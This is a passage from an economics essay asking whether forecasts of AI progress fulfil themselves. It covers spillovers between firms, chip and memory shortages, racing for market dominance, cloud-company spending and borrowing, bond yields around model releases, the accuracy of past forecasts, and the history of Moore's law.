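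Published research is another channel. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) looks at Chinese patents that apply AI in particular technical fields. It finds that when research institutions filed more of these patents in a field, companies later filed more in the same field. Patents by private individuals had no such effect, which makes it less likely that institutions and companies were simply following a fashion. Even so, institutions may have moved first into fields where companies were already planning to work.

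*The network advantage* (2026), a study of AI patenting across regions, finds that the benefit of scientific knowledge from elsewhere varies with how much firms spend on research and who owns them. Privately owned companies gained the most. If a firm needs its own research to use other people's, the two are complements.

Workers with AI skills also benefit firms other than their employers. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) compares firms' productivity with the pool of AI workers at other firms, using about 49,000 yearly observations. Doubling that pool is associated with about 0.35% higher productivity, roughly a third of the gain from doubling a firm's own AI staff. AI workers at firms with flat hierarchies seem to account for all of the effect. The study covers firms that employ AI workers in general, so the effect could be much larger or smaller among laboratories that develop leading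 models. Higher productivity also doesn't show that firms invest more in response.

Customers probably create spillovers as well. A company that has reorganised its accounts department around one AI system can switch to another more easily than it adopted the first. The first supplier bears much of the cost of persuading and training the customer, and later suppliers share the benefit.

Contracts are turning some of these spillovers into private returns. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes these contracts in *Progress and peril*, a chapter of its 2026 annual report. Chip makers and cloud companies buy stakes in AI laboratories, and the laboratories commit to buying chips or computing power for several years. A chip maker with such a stake gains from the laboratory's growth as well as from its orders, and so has more reason to expand.

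BIS warns that if the largest buyers cut their orders, many borrowers along the supply chain could struggle to replace the revenue and pay their debts. Even a laboratory that still believed in its products might then find that its builder had failed or that lenders had left the industry. This kind of complementarity could make pessimism self-fulfilling, even if optimism is not.

### Scarce chips and electricity

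Companies at the same stage of production compete for inputs, and in 2025 there was almost no spare supply of some of them. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory that year, but only about 12% of advanced logic chips, the processors themselves. They could get more logic chips by outbidding makers of phones and computers, but to get more memory or packaging they had to bid almost entirely against one another.

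Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024, shortly before new American export controls closed off that market. In the following quarter, the four American designers' share of world supply jumped. Epoch AI attributes the increase partly to the collapse in Chinese demand and partly to the designers' own growing orders. Much of the memory that Chinese companies could no longer buy evidently went to the American designers.

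Suppose expectations rise and everyone doubles spending on chips. The number of extra chips this buys depends on how readily manufacturers can increase supply.

| Rise in chip supply for a 1% rise in price (%) | Extra chips when spending doubles (%) | Rise in price (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 59 |
| 1 | 41 | 41 |
| 3 | 68 | 19 |

In the first row, optimism makes chip manufacturers richer but does not advance AI research. In the second, each 1% increase in spending buys only a third of a per cent more chips, which weakens the whole loop from forecast to progress in the same proportion.

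The supply of computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and says they may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Memory chips are one example of how hard it is to expand supply quickly. Making one bit of high-bandwidth memory uses factory capacity that could have made about three bits of ordinary memory (Sharma, 2026, *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*). The research firm TrendForce expected average prices of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, to rise by 50% to 55% in the first quarter of 2026. Analysts expect supply to cover about 60% of demand for high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2027 (cited in Maruccia, *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*). Most new factories will not open until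 2027 or 2028.

Electricity adds to the problem because its use rises with spending on chips. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on chips needs about as much power as it did before, since chips have become more energy-efficient about as fast as they have become cheaper per calculation. BIS reports that demand from data centres is already putting pressure on electricity prices and that grid equipment is also in short supply. The supply of skilled researchers may be even slower to grow, since training one takes years.

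Shortages lower each company's return, but they can still lead companies to buy sooner. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 today and will earn $50,000 over its life. If rivals stay out of the market, the chip will cost the same next year, and a cautious company can wait to see whether customers appear. If rivals are ordering, the price next year may be $45,000, which cuts the profit from waiting from $20,000 to $5,000. Rivals' orders make buying now more attractive relative to waiting, even though they don't raise the chip's earnings. Adserà and Ray's argument for waiting fails under this condition.

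A belief in a coming shortage can fulfil itself, because companies that expect a shortage order early and their orders bring it about. BIS observes that firms are trying to lock in future capacity with long contracts, which may amplify over-investment and leave them more exposed if demand disappoints. Some of the orders that memory makers cannot fill may be precautionary. A self-fulfilling shortage leads to more technological progress only if manufacturers respond by building factories.

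Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the risk that suppliers will respond to today's memory shortage by building too much capacity. Companies that had waited would then buy cheaply, at the expense of those whose orders paid for the expansion. If buyers came to expect this, they would have an incentive to wait instead of ordering early.

Shortages also spread to finished AI services. AI Central's *Sold Out* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Google told Meta it could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy. Meta asked employees to use AI more sparingly and moved some work to its own model, Muse Spark. In this case Google's lack of capacity raised the return on Meta's investment, so the two companies' investments were substitutes.

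### Racing for a dominant position

Companies may all invest heavily even when each one's investment hurts the others. BIS suggests that part of the spending reflects a perception that only a few companies with superior technology will dominate the market. It models this as a contest in which the sector's total payoff minus cost falls as competition drives investment up, and could become negative in adverse scenarios.

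A textbook contest, simpler than a real market, shows why this doesn't have to involve complementarity. Suppose the winner will earn $1 trillion, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. The table shows how much spending would be most profitable for one company.

| Rivals' total spending ($ billion) | Company's best response ($ billion) | Its expected profit ($ billion) |
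|---|---|---|
| 100 | 216 | 468 |
| 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 640 | 160 | 40 |
| 810 | 90 | 10 |

Rivals' spending always reduces the company's profit. When rivals together spend less than $250 billion, an increase in their spending makes it worthwhile for the company to spend more too. Above $250 billion, an increase makes it worthwhile to spend less. Five identical companies would each spend $160 billion, or $800 billion in total, to win $1 trillion. If the prize turns out to be worth only $700 billion, they lose $100 billion in total.

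This contest has only one equilibrium. If every company's estimate of the prize doubled, spending would double too. The extra spending would not make the higher estimate correct, because the size of the prize does not depend on how much the companies spend. Spending could enlarge the prize if the companies' research made AI more valuable to all of them, or attracted enough customers and suppliers to expand the market. The race could then help finance progress that later justified the forecast.

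Real companies may respond less smoothly than the table suggests. If a small lead wins nearly the whole market, a company that cannot match its rivals may do better to leave than to invest a little less. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Companies this large can capture more of the benefits of their own investment and need fewer others to follow them. They also affect input prices more when they compete for the same chips.

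### Imitation

A laboratory's lead does not last long. In cybersecurity, models whose weights anyone can download trail the best closed models by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States' sixteenfold advantage over China in training computation should give it a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about 6.5 months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Published methods could plausibly explain some of the difference, and the 13-month estimate assumes a stable relationship between computation and capability.

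The effect on private returns could be large. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and is useful for two years. While the developer has no close competitor, it earns $1 billion a month above running costs, and customers gain another $1 billion a month. Once copies appear, competition ends those earnings, more people can afford the model, and customers gain $2.5 billion a month.

| Over two years ($ billion) | Copies after 13 months | Copies after 6.5 months |
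|---|---|---|
| Developer's earnings | 13.0 | 6.5 |
| Developer's profit after development costs | 3.0 | −3.5 |
| Customers' gain | 40.5 | 50.3 |
| Total gain | 43.5 | 46.8 |

Faster copying makes the model more valuable to society but turns the developer's profit into a loss. The table leaves out the cost of making the copies. A developer who foresaw the loss would not build the model, so nobody would benefit. Real developers keep some customers after copies appear because of reliability, service or habit. The growth of AI revenue shows that imitation has not yet removed the incentive to invest, though imitation does seem to put pressure on prices. Heffernan notes that Chinese models, which are cheap and often free to download, have frequently led the usage rankings on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies.

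Investment by the leader makes investment more worthwhile for an imitator, since a better model provides better material to copy. But investment by imitators threatens the leader, which has less reason to invest when it expects them to invest more. Shared optimism therefore cannot produce a self-fulfilling boom between them, as it could between two firms whose investments are complements. Cheap copies do help companies that build products on AI models, and the success of these companies raises demand for chips and data centres. Imitation may therefore move the returns from AI investment to other parts of the industry without reducing the total.

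### A test that separates spillovers from rivalry

AI companies can help and harm each other at the same time, so we can learn little about these effects by simply comparing their investments. If a breakthrough makes AI more profitable, every company will invest more, and their investments will look like complements even if each company would prefer that the others stopped investing.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, found a way around both problems for American firms in general. They measured how close firms are in the technologies they work on and, separately, in the markets they sell in. Research by companies that patent similar inventions but sell to different customers should raise a firm's productivity and market value, because the firm can learn from them without competing with them. Its market value should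 fall when the research is done by companies that share its customers but not its technologies, since they can take its business and it has little to learn from them.

They then used changes in federal and state tax incentives for research. If a tax change leads one firm to do more research, and its neighbour's value or productivity changes afterwards, a shared breakthrough is an unlikely explanation. Technological spillovers outweighed rivalry, so the gross return to society was at least twice the private return. In a 2007 version, with data for 1980 to 2001, Bloom and colleagues also studied three high-technology sectors separately and found both spillovers and rivalry there.

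The ratio of social to private returns depends on how one counts business taken from rivals. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026) quotes Bloom and colleagues' estimated returns as 55.0% for society and 20.7% for the firm. Their private return includes part of the output that rivals lose. The 2026 study applies the same accounting to 831 innovating firms and gets a ratio of 2.62, close to theirs. The ratio is 5.01 when the private return excludes rivals' lost output, and 6.24 in a calculation based on welfare instead of output. The study also finds that the usual allowance for output lost by rivals, half of their loss, is too low, and puts the proportion at 76% in its main case.

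A high social return alone would not make optimism self-fulfilling, since spillovers can exist without complementarity. A test for AI would therefore also need to track a third outcome, whether a laboratory invests more when its neighbours invest more for reasons unrelated to the technology.

Nobody appears to have published such a test for the companies that develop leading AI models. The studies of Chinese patents and of AI workers cover parts of it, but neither separates the effect of developers learning from one another and the effect of competition between them. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to publish would show how much each laboratory gains from its own research. To measure how laboratories affect one another, economists would also need to know which methods the laboratories share, which customers they compete for and how each one's revenue or market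 value responds to the others' research.

Some of this information is becoming available. In September 2026, Epoch AI published a first set of data on how five leading laboratories use computing power. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, how their price moves when a rival announces a new data centre could show whether investors think the project will help or hurt Anthropic. The price might also move because the announcement reveals something about the technology. Patents are a poor guide to what laboratories know, because laboratories keep much of their research secret. Papers and staff moves between companies might be better guides.

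Five laboratories are very few for a statistical test. The leading ones sell similar models to similar customers, so laboratories with similar technology also tend to be close competitors, which makes it hard to separate the effects of learning from those of rivalry. Adding chip designers, robot makers and drug companies that use AI would make the sample more varied.

It is also hard to find an outside cause of changes in investment. Tax incentives may be too small to matter to a company spending tens of billions of dollars. Export controls have large enough effects, and the American government has tightened and loosened them several times since 2022. But it did so partly in response to AI progress, and the controls also freed scarce memory chips for American companies while holding back Chinese competitors. A delayed grid connection or a fire at a chip factory might provide a cleaner test,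 if it affected some laboratories much more than others.

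## Observation: do forecasts of AI progress move money and people?

A forecast can speed up AI only if it changes what people spend or where they work. Among companies in general, expectations and spending move together. In *Expectations and Investment* (2016), Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer used a quarterly Duke University survey that asks American chief financial officers how fast they expect their company's earnings to grow. Companies whose officers expected faster growth planned to invest more, and later invested more. Expectations helped explain investment even after the economists controlled for Tobin's q and other standard measures.

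The officers also made predictable mistakes, expecting too much after good years and too little after bad ones, so some of the investment probably rested on beliefs that the facts did not justify. Their optimism did not raise earnings by as much as they expected, or their forecasts would have been right. For a single company, this looks like amplification at most. A whole industry could behave differently, because companies that invest together can enlarge one another's markets, but the survey does not test this.

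### What the cloud companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle do most of the spending on AI data centres. Wachter and Wachter collected figures on these companies' capital spending from company filings and forecasts.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending ($ billion) | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
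| Relative to US GDP (%) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Relative to US private investment in fixed assets (%) | 3.3 | 4.3 | 7.1 | 13.7 | 19.2 |

The percentages are approximate because the companies also build abroad and spend some of the money on warehouses and offices. In 2023 the total was still only $150 billion, although ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and changed many people's expectations within weeks. Even a forecast that everyone believes may take a year or more to affect construction.

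Financial analysts' consensus forecast for the five companies' 2026 spending rose from roughly $480 billion at the start of the year to nearly $690 billion in May, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

This spending raises output before the new data centres do any useful work. According to Wachter and Wachter, AI investment accounted for about a fifth of US growth over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, attributes essentially all of that quarter's growth to it. The figures may differ because one covers a year and the other a quarter. A forecast that AI will raise economic growth can come partly true through construction alone, whether or not the technology has improved.

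### From cash flow to borrowing

The investor Tunguz estimates that the five companies used to spend about 40% of their operating cash flow on capital projects and will spend 90% in 2026. Advisor Perspectives puts the current figure at 94%. At that level, companies that could once have doubled their investment from their own cash flow have to raise almost every extra dollar from lenders or shareholders.

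The Bank of England reported in November that these companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026 (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). That is more than twice the 2025 figure and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (World Journal, *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*). The companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion.

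Some of the borrowing does not appear in the companies' own accounts. Meta, for example, sold 80% of its roughly $30 billion Hyperion data centre project to outside investors. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outsiders will supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion the cloud companies need for computing between 2025 and 2028.

Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* (2026) points out that companies were largely insulated from bond yields when they paid from their own funds, but no longer are. According to the summary of the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the share prices of AI companies rest on forecasts of strong earnings, which depend partly on "continued access to financing". Since investors are more willing to finance a company with a high share price, confidence in the companies' finances partly supports itself.

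The turn to debt probably also changes which forecasts matter. A shareholder's potential gains have no limit if AI succeeds, whereas a lender receives only the agreed interest and worries mainly about default. As debt replaces shares, optimistic forecasts should therefore bring in less money and pessimistic ones should drive away more. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a BIS bulletin, observes that share prices have run far ahead of prices in debt markets. According to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026), the Bank of England found that some private credit funds had already become choosier about AI projects.

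### Laboratories that depend on investors

A forecast should matter most to a company that cannot yet cover its spending without outside money. Suppose a laboratory has $20 billion of revenue and wants to spend $50 billion. If investors value it at $600 billion, it can raise the other $30 billion by selling a 5% stake. If they value it at $100 billion, it would have to sell 30%, and its owners would probably choose to spend less. A cloud company with $150 billion of cash flow could spend the same $50 billion at either valuation.

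Wang and Chen (2026) find in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that the largest suppliers of chips and cloud services have substantial revenue and high margins, while the valuations of some private laboratories depend mainly on productivity gains expected far in the future.

Beliefs about the laboratories also affect the cloud companies' budgets. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and could not finance large data centres on their own. By signing contracts with cloud companies, which can borrow cheaply, the laboratories in effect use those companies' credit. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on its commitments to supply the two laboratories with seven gigawatts of computing capacity. If investors stopped funding the laboratories, Amazon might have to find other customers for that capacity or build less of it.

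But the laboratories are becoming less dependent on investors' belief in future progress. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. Forecasts may have had the most influence some years earlier, when the laboratories had few customers and the number of chips they could use depended on how much money they raised from investors.

### Who moves towards AI, and who moves away

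Cunningham and colleagues found that staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year. Expectations probably play a part, since laboratories pay recruits partly in shares, which are worth more to people who expect the company to succeed. But the laboratories also have more revenue and more work, and would have hired many people anyway.

Fewer students, by contrast, are studying computer science in the US. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026), in Business Standard, reports figures from the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects data from American colleges. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Over two years, enrolment in the field fell by 18% in undergraduate programmes and 27% in graduate programmes.

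A forecast that AI will soon write most software gives students a reason to study something else, so it can drive away talent even as it attracts investors. Enrolment in computing could also fall for other reasons. Entry-level programming jobs have already become scarcer, so some students are reacting to the current job market. Graduate programmes also depend on foreign students, whose numbers vary with visa policy.

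The fall in computer science enrolment is likely to have little effect on AI progress for several years. Leading laboratories employ thousands of people, while American computer science programmes enrol hundreds of thousands, and undergraduates who chose another subject in 2026 would not have graduated until about 2030. The fall in graduate enrolment matters more, because laboratories recruit many of their researchers from doctoral programmes.

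In the longer run, if too few people learn to program, the shortage could either confirm the forecast or undermine it. It would give companies more reason to automate programming, but it would also raise programmers' pay and draw students back. Forecasts of the job market for programmers could then alternate for years between being too pessimistic and too optimistic.

### Bond yields around model releases

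Financial markets can show how investors react to AI news before anyone builds or hires in response. But a company's share price depends both on the profits investors expect and on how much they value future money. Government bonds promise fixed payments, so their yields mainly reflect how much investors value future money.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies US government bond yields around releases of major AI models. The 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released one. Standard theory predicts that yields will rise if investors expect AI to make everyone much richer or fear that it will kill them, because in either case they have less reason to save now.

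Yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers had early access to some models.

Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Forecasters moved the expected arrival of general AI closer at about the time of 17 releases, and further away at about the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases that suggested faster progress, and yields showed no significant change around the rest.

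To test whether the results could be due to chance, they compared them with results from 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. The table shows how often the random dates produced results at least as extreme, after a correction for testing many bonds at once.

| Period around the release | All releases (%) | Faster-progress releases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trading days either side | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| 30 trading days either side | 13.2 | 4.0 |

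The evidence is therefore strong for the shorter period and weaker for the longer one. A few unusual dates could distort such a small sample. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. Dropping any three dates did not reverse the result for the faster-progress releases, although some combinations made it statistically insignificant. The 2025 releases, which the first version of the study did not cover, point in the same direction.

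It is much less clear what investors were thinking. In a simple model with one typical consumer, the average release either lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points (1.47 points over all 30 releases) or lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 percentage points. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) used one word, "No", to introduce the abstract of the first version.

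That reading is hard to accept. It implies that investors repeatedly became gloomier about growth when AI did better than expected, and that 30 releases removed most of the growth in consumption per person that Americans are used to. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions implausible and discuss three alternatives:

- AI may enrich people who own shares while threatening the wages of people who hold safe bonds. The second group then saves more, even though total growth rises.
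- AI may enrich people who save much of their income, as in Caballero's model, so that more money goes into safe assets.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues for an explanation of falling yields that does not require lower growth expectations.

The third explanation fits the data worst, because the price of insurance against a US government default did not clearly change around the releases. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) gives the first two some support. It found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Closed models probably leave more of the gains with a few companies and their shareholders. The difference would be hard to explain if investors cared only about how capable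 a model was.

Lower yields have only a tiny direct effect on the loop from forecasts to progress. A fall of 0.1 percentage points would save the cloud companies about $0.3 billion a year on $305 billion of debt. Share prices would be a more powerful channel, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response in either the S&P 500 index or Nvidia's shares. Share prices fluctuate so much that 30 dates may be too few to detect one. They did find that the gap between corporate and government bond yields widened around the disappointing releases, which suggests that bad news about AI can make borrowing harder.

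### When forecasts and money have a common cause

Forecasts and investment both respond to real progress, so they would rise together even if no investor read a forecast. This can make the loop look much stronger than it is. In the straight-line economy of the first section, each extra point of expected progress adds 0.6 of a point to actual progress. Suppose technical news also varies from year to year, and news that directly adds a point of progress also raises the forecast by a point. Suppose such news accounts for 80% of the variation in forecasts, and unfounded optimism or pessimism accounts for the rest. An economist who compares years with high and low forecasts will then find that an extra point of forecast goes with 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 points of progress. Because this is more than one-for-one, it would suggest that several forecasts could be self-fulfilling, even though this economy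 has only one self-consistent forecast.

Looking at investment instead of forecasts has the same problem. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the estimated spending for 2027 makes sense if AI has become about 2.7 times as productive, but mistaken optimism or a race for the market could explain the same spending. A belief inferred from investment also cannot be independent evidence that beliefs cause investment.

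### Forecasts that were too low

If forecasts of AI progress were self-fulfilling, they should have come roughly true. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most had been too low. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

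| Forecast | Made by | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
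| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Some forecasters did better, though they were looking only about a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey about benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Most of the other forecasts were fairly close, although the median for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low.

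Todd's results show that consensus forecasts did not simply confirm themselves. Researchers expected AI to need about 30 more years to solve a famous problem, and AI solved it sooner. But this does not rule out a self-fulfilling boom. In the S-shaped economy, once expected progress passes 30%, actual progress exceeds the forecast until it reaches 41.3%, so people who extrapolate are too pessimistic throughout that rise. However, their error in that example never exceeds about one percentage point, while Todd and the experts were often wrong by a factor of two or more. Ordinary mistakes explain much of this larger error. Todd was unsure whether the faster progress after 2024 would last, and often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new.

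The forecasts of AI company leaders may also be more relevant than the consensus, because these leaders order chips and superforecasters do not. Their forecasts were more accurate, as one would expect if the people who control the money can make their predictions come true. They were still slightly too optimistic, which is also consistent with amplification.

There are at least four other explanations for the accuracy of company leaders' forecasts. Leaders see unreleased models, so some of their forecasts describe results they already have. They also decide when to release their models, so their predictions of those dates are closer to plans than to forecasts. People who expected rapid progress were more likely to start AI companies, and a period of rapid progress would make their forecasts look good whatever they did. Finally, leaders have reason to exaggerate when raising money, and progress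 may have been fast enough to match their exaggerated forecasts.

*AI 2027* is some evidence against the view that forecasts were accurate because the forecasters controlled money. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in that scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts, and its writers do not direct any company's spending. Two comparisons would help to settle the question. If either inside knowledge or control improves forecasts, company leaders should predict their own laboratory's progress better than a rival's. If only inside knowledge matters, engineers who see the same unreleased models but have no say over budgets should predict as well as their leaders.

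### Forecasts that undo themselves

A forecast of rapid progress can also lead people to prevent it, as in Merton's "suicidal prophecy". In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei, who had earlier worried about relying on a forecast and buying too many chips, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under the proposal, laboratories would, among other things, wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

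If a laboratory produced such a model every 180 days and could do nothing useful while it waited, the delay would lengthen each cycle to 240 to 270 days and reduce the pace by a quarter to a third. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with their existing models. In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law.

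Regulation can weaken the loop without reversing progress. Suppose that in the straight-line economy, each extra point of expected progress leads governments to impose restrictions that reduce progress by half a point. The response of progress to expectations then falls from 0.6 to 0.1. A better chip that directly adds one point raises progress by 1.1 points in total, compared with 2.5 points without the restrictions.

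Local opposition works faster than legislation. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks it in the United States, counted $64 billion of data-centre projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise, so they are reacting to the construction rather than the forecast behind it. Some of these projects can move elsewhere, in which case opposition delays the investment but doesn't stop it entirely.

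Heavy borrowing can also make a forecast less likely to come true. The Bank of England thinks AI companies may need so much money that they push up real interest rates around the world, according to World Journal. Higher rates would make new data centres more expensive to finance, so companies acting on the same optimistic forecast would raise one another's costs.

### An experiment that could separate belief from progress

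If a widely reported AI test result turned out to be a scoring error, it would have changed investors' beliefs about progress without any change in the technology. Economists could track the money raised in the months before the error was discovered.

The best comparison would be between laboratories that need outside money and laboratories that, like Google DeepMind, belong to rich companies. Both would have the same technology available, but the false news should raise budgets more at the laboratories that depend on investors. If those laboratories' models also improved faster over the next year or two, the forecast would probably have caused some of the improvement.

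Even this comparison could exaggerate the benefit to AI as a whole, because laboratories with new money would bid for chips that Google also wants, which might slow Google's progress. Economists would therefore need to measure total progress too. They would also need several such events, since a handful of laboratories could differ for many reasons.

The fall in AI shares in November 2026 was a rough version of the experiment. World Journal reports that companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week, led by Nvidia, before recovering part of it. Milliken and Seers mention turmoil at the top of Nvidia, which is a management problem rather than a change in what AI can do. But investors were also worried about AI companies' prospects, and trouble at Nvidia could affect the supply of chips. If laboratories raising money that month cut their plans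 while others with similar models did not, the fall in confidence would be a likely cause.

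## Case histories: chips, railways, fibre and earlier AI booms

The AI boom is still going on, so nobody knows yet how its forecasts will turn out. Older booms have finished, so for each one we can ask whether the forecast came before the investment, whether the investment produced the progress people had forecast, and whether that progress would have come anyway. The computer chip is the most promising case of a self-fulfilling forecast.

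### From 60 components to 60,000

In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratory at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to forecast the next ten years of his industry. Moore (2006) recalls in *Moore's Law at 40* that he had only a few data points, from a single transistor in 1959 to an unreleased device with about 60 components. The number of components had roughly doubled every year, so he extended the trend to 1975 and got about 60,000.

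Moore's forecast followed six years of investment and progress, so it did not start them. It was also a sales argument, meant to show that chips would become the cheapest way to build electronics. The military bought most chips at the time, while other customers found them expensive and doubted their reliability. Others in the industry were guessing too. At a conference in 1964, three executives separately forecast how many logic gates the industry would make in a year, how many would fit on one silicon wafer, and what a wafer would cost. Together, their forecasts implied that the industry would spend only $30,000 a year on manufacturing.

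Moore's forecast for 1975 came true. That year he predicted that doubling would slow from every year to every two years, but only after about five more years. He was counting on a new type of memory chip at Intel, which he had co-founded in 1968. Stray radiation turned out to erase data from these chips, and the slowdown came at once. Between 1975 and 1980, doubling every year would multiply the number of components on a chip by 32, while doubling every two years would multiply it by less than six.

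This failure is weak evidence about self-fulfilling forecasts, because few people had acted on the forecast. Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning a business around it (*Establishing Moore's Law*, 2006). The paper also finds that the law looks accurate partly because Moore and others revised it as the industry changed, adjusting the doubling time and later the type of chip they counted. In 1977 Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted Moore's graph in two popular articles without explaining that Moore had left out the chips of 1965 to 1968, which fell short of what was technically possible.

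### Rivals and roadmaps

From the late 1970s, the density of memory chips grew more steadily, doubling about every 26 months. Mollick gives much of the credit to Japanese competition. Between 1976 and 1979, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) organised five electronics companies to improve chip manufacturing and paid 40% of the cost. Most American firms then tried ambitious new designs for the next memory chip and fell behind schedule. In earlier years this would have delayed the whole generation of chips, but Japanese firms had upgraded their previous design instead and reached the market almost two years ahead. After that, a firm that fell behind the usual pace lost customers, and one that tried to run ahead of it risked losing them too.

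Firms can compete in this way without believing in Moore's law, as long as they expect their rivals to keep going. Moore himself gives belief a larger role. Firms had been doubling density about every three years by shrinking components. Once they recognised the pattern, they moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead of one another, which raised the annual gain from 26% to 41%. He writes that the trend accelerated "as a result of people recognizing the slope", so progress outpaced the forecast rather than exactly fulfilling it.

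In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, Lécuyer (2020) describes a more deliberate strategy. Intel could not keep to Moore's law unless other companies developed the necessary materials and machines, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and later helped to set up the industry's roadmaps. This is consistent with what Moore told Mollick about 1975, because the roadmaps came much later. American companies published national roadmaps in the 1990s, and groups from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan took part in an international edition at the end of the decade.

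Each edition of the semiconductor roadmap listed the feature sizes that chips should reach over about the next 15 years, and what lithography machines, materials and testing equipment would have to achieve by then. Requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet appeared in red.

Companies needed a common date because their investments were complements. A lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon, takes years to develop and is of little use until a suitable light-sensitive coating exists and chip makers are ready to buy. Suppose a machine maker and a coating maker each spend $1 billion and finish on time, but the chip maker starts production two years late. At an interest rate of 10%, the delay costs each supplier about $210 million. A roadmap made such delays less likely. It also let chip designers and computer makers start on products before anyone could manufacture the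 chips.

Strong complementarity can create multiple equilibria. A chip industry could settle on a three-year cycle or a two-year cycle, and either would confirm what its members expected. Moore's account suggests that both were technically possible for a time. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* argues that the law was in no way inevitable and became a self-fulfilling prophecy because companies worked to keep it going. But the industry's roadmap contained the engineers' best knowledge of what they could build, so it was not a sunspot, a signal unrelated to fundamentals. Competition might have pushed firms to roughly the same pace without it.

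Magnetic disks suggest that fast, steady progress does not need a famous forecast. Scientific American reported in 2005 that the data stored on a square inch of disk had increased about 50-million-fold since 1956, a doubling every 1.9 years. The trend got its popular name, Kryder's law, only that year. The comparison with chips is imperfect, because disk makers knew their own trend and better chips were expanding the market for the computers that used their disks.

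### Eighteen times the research

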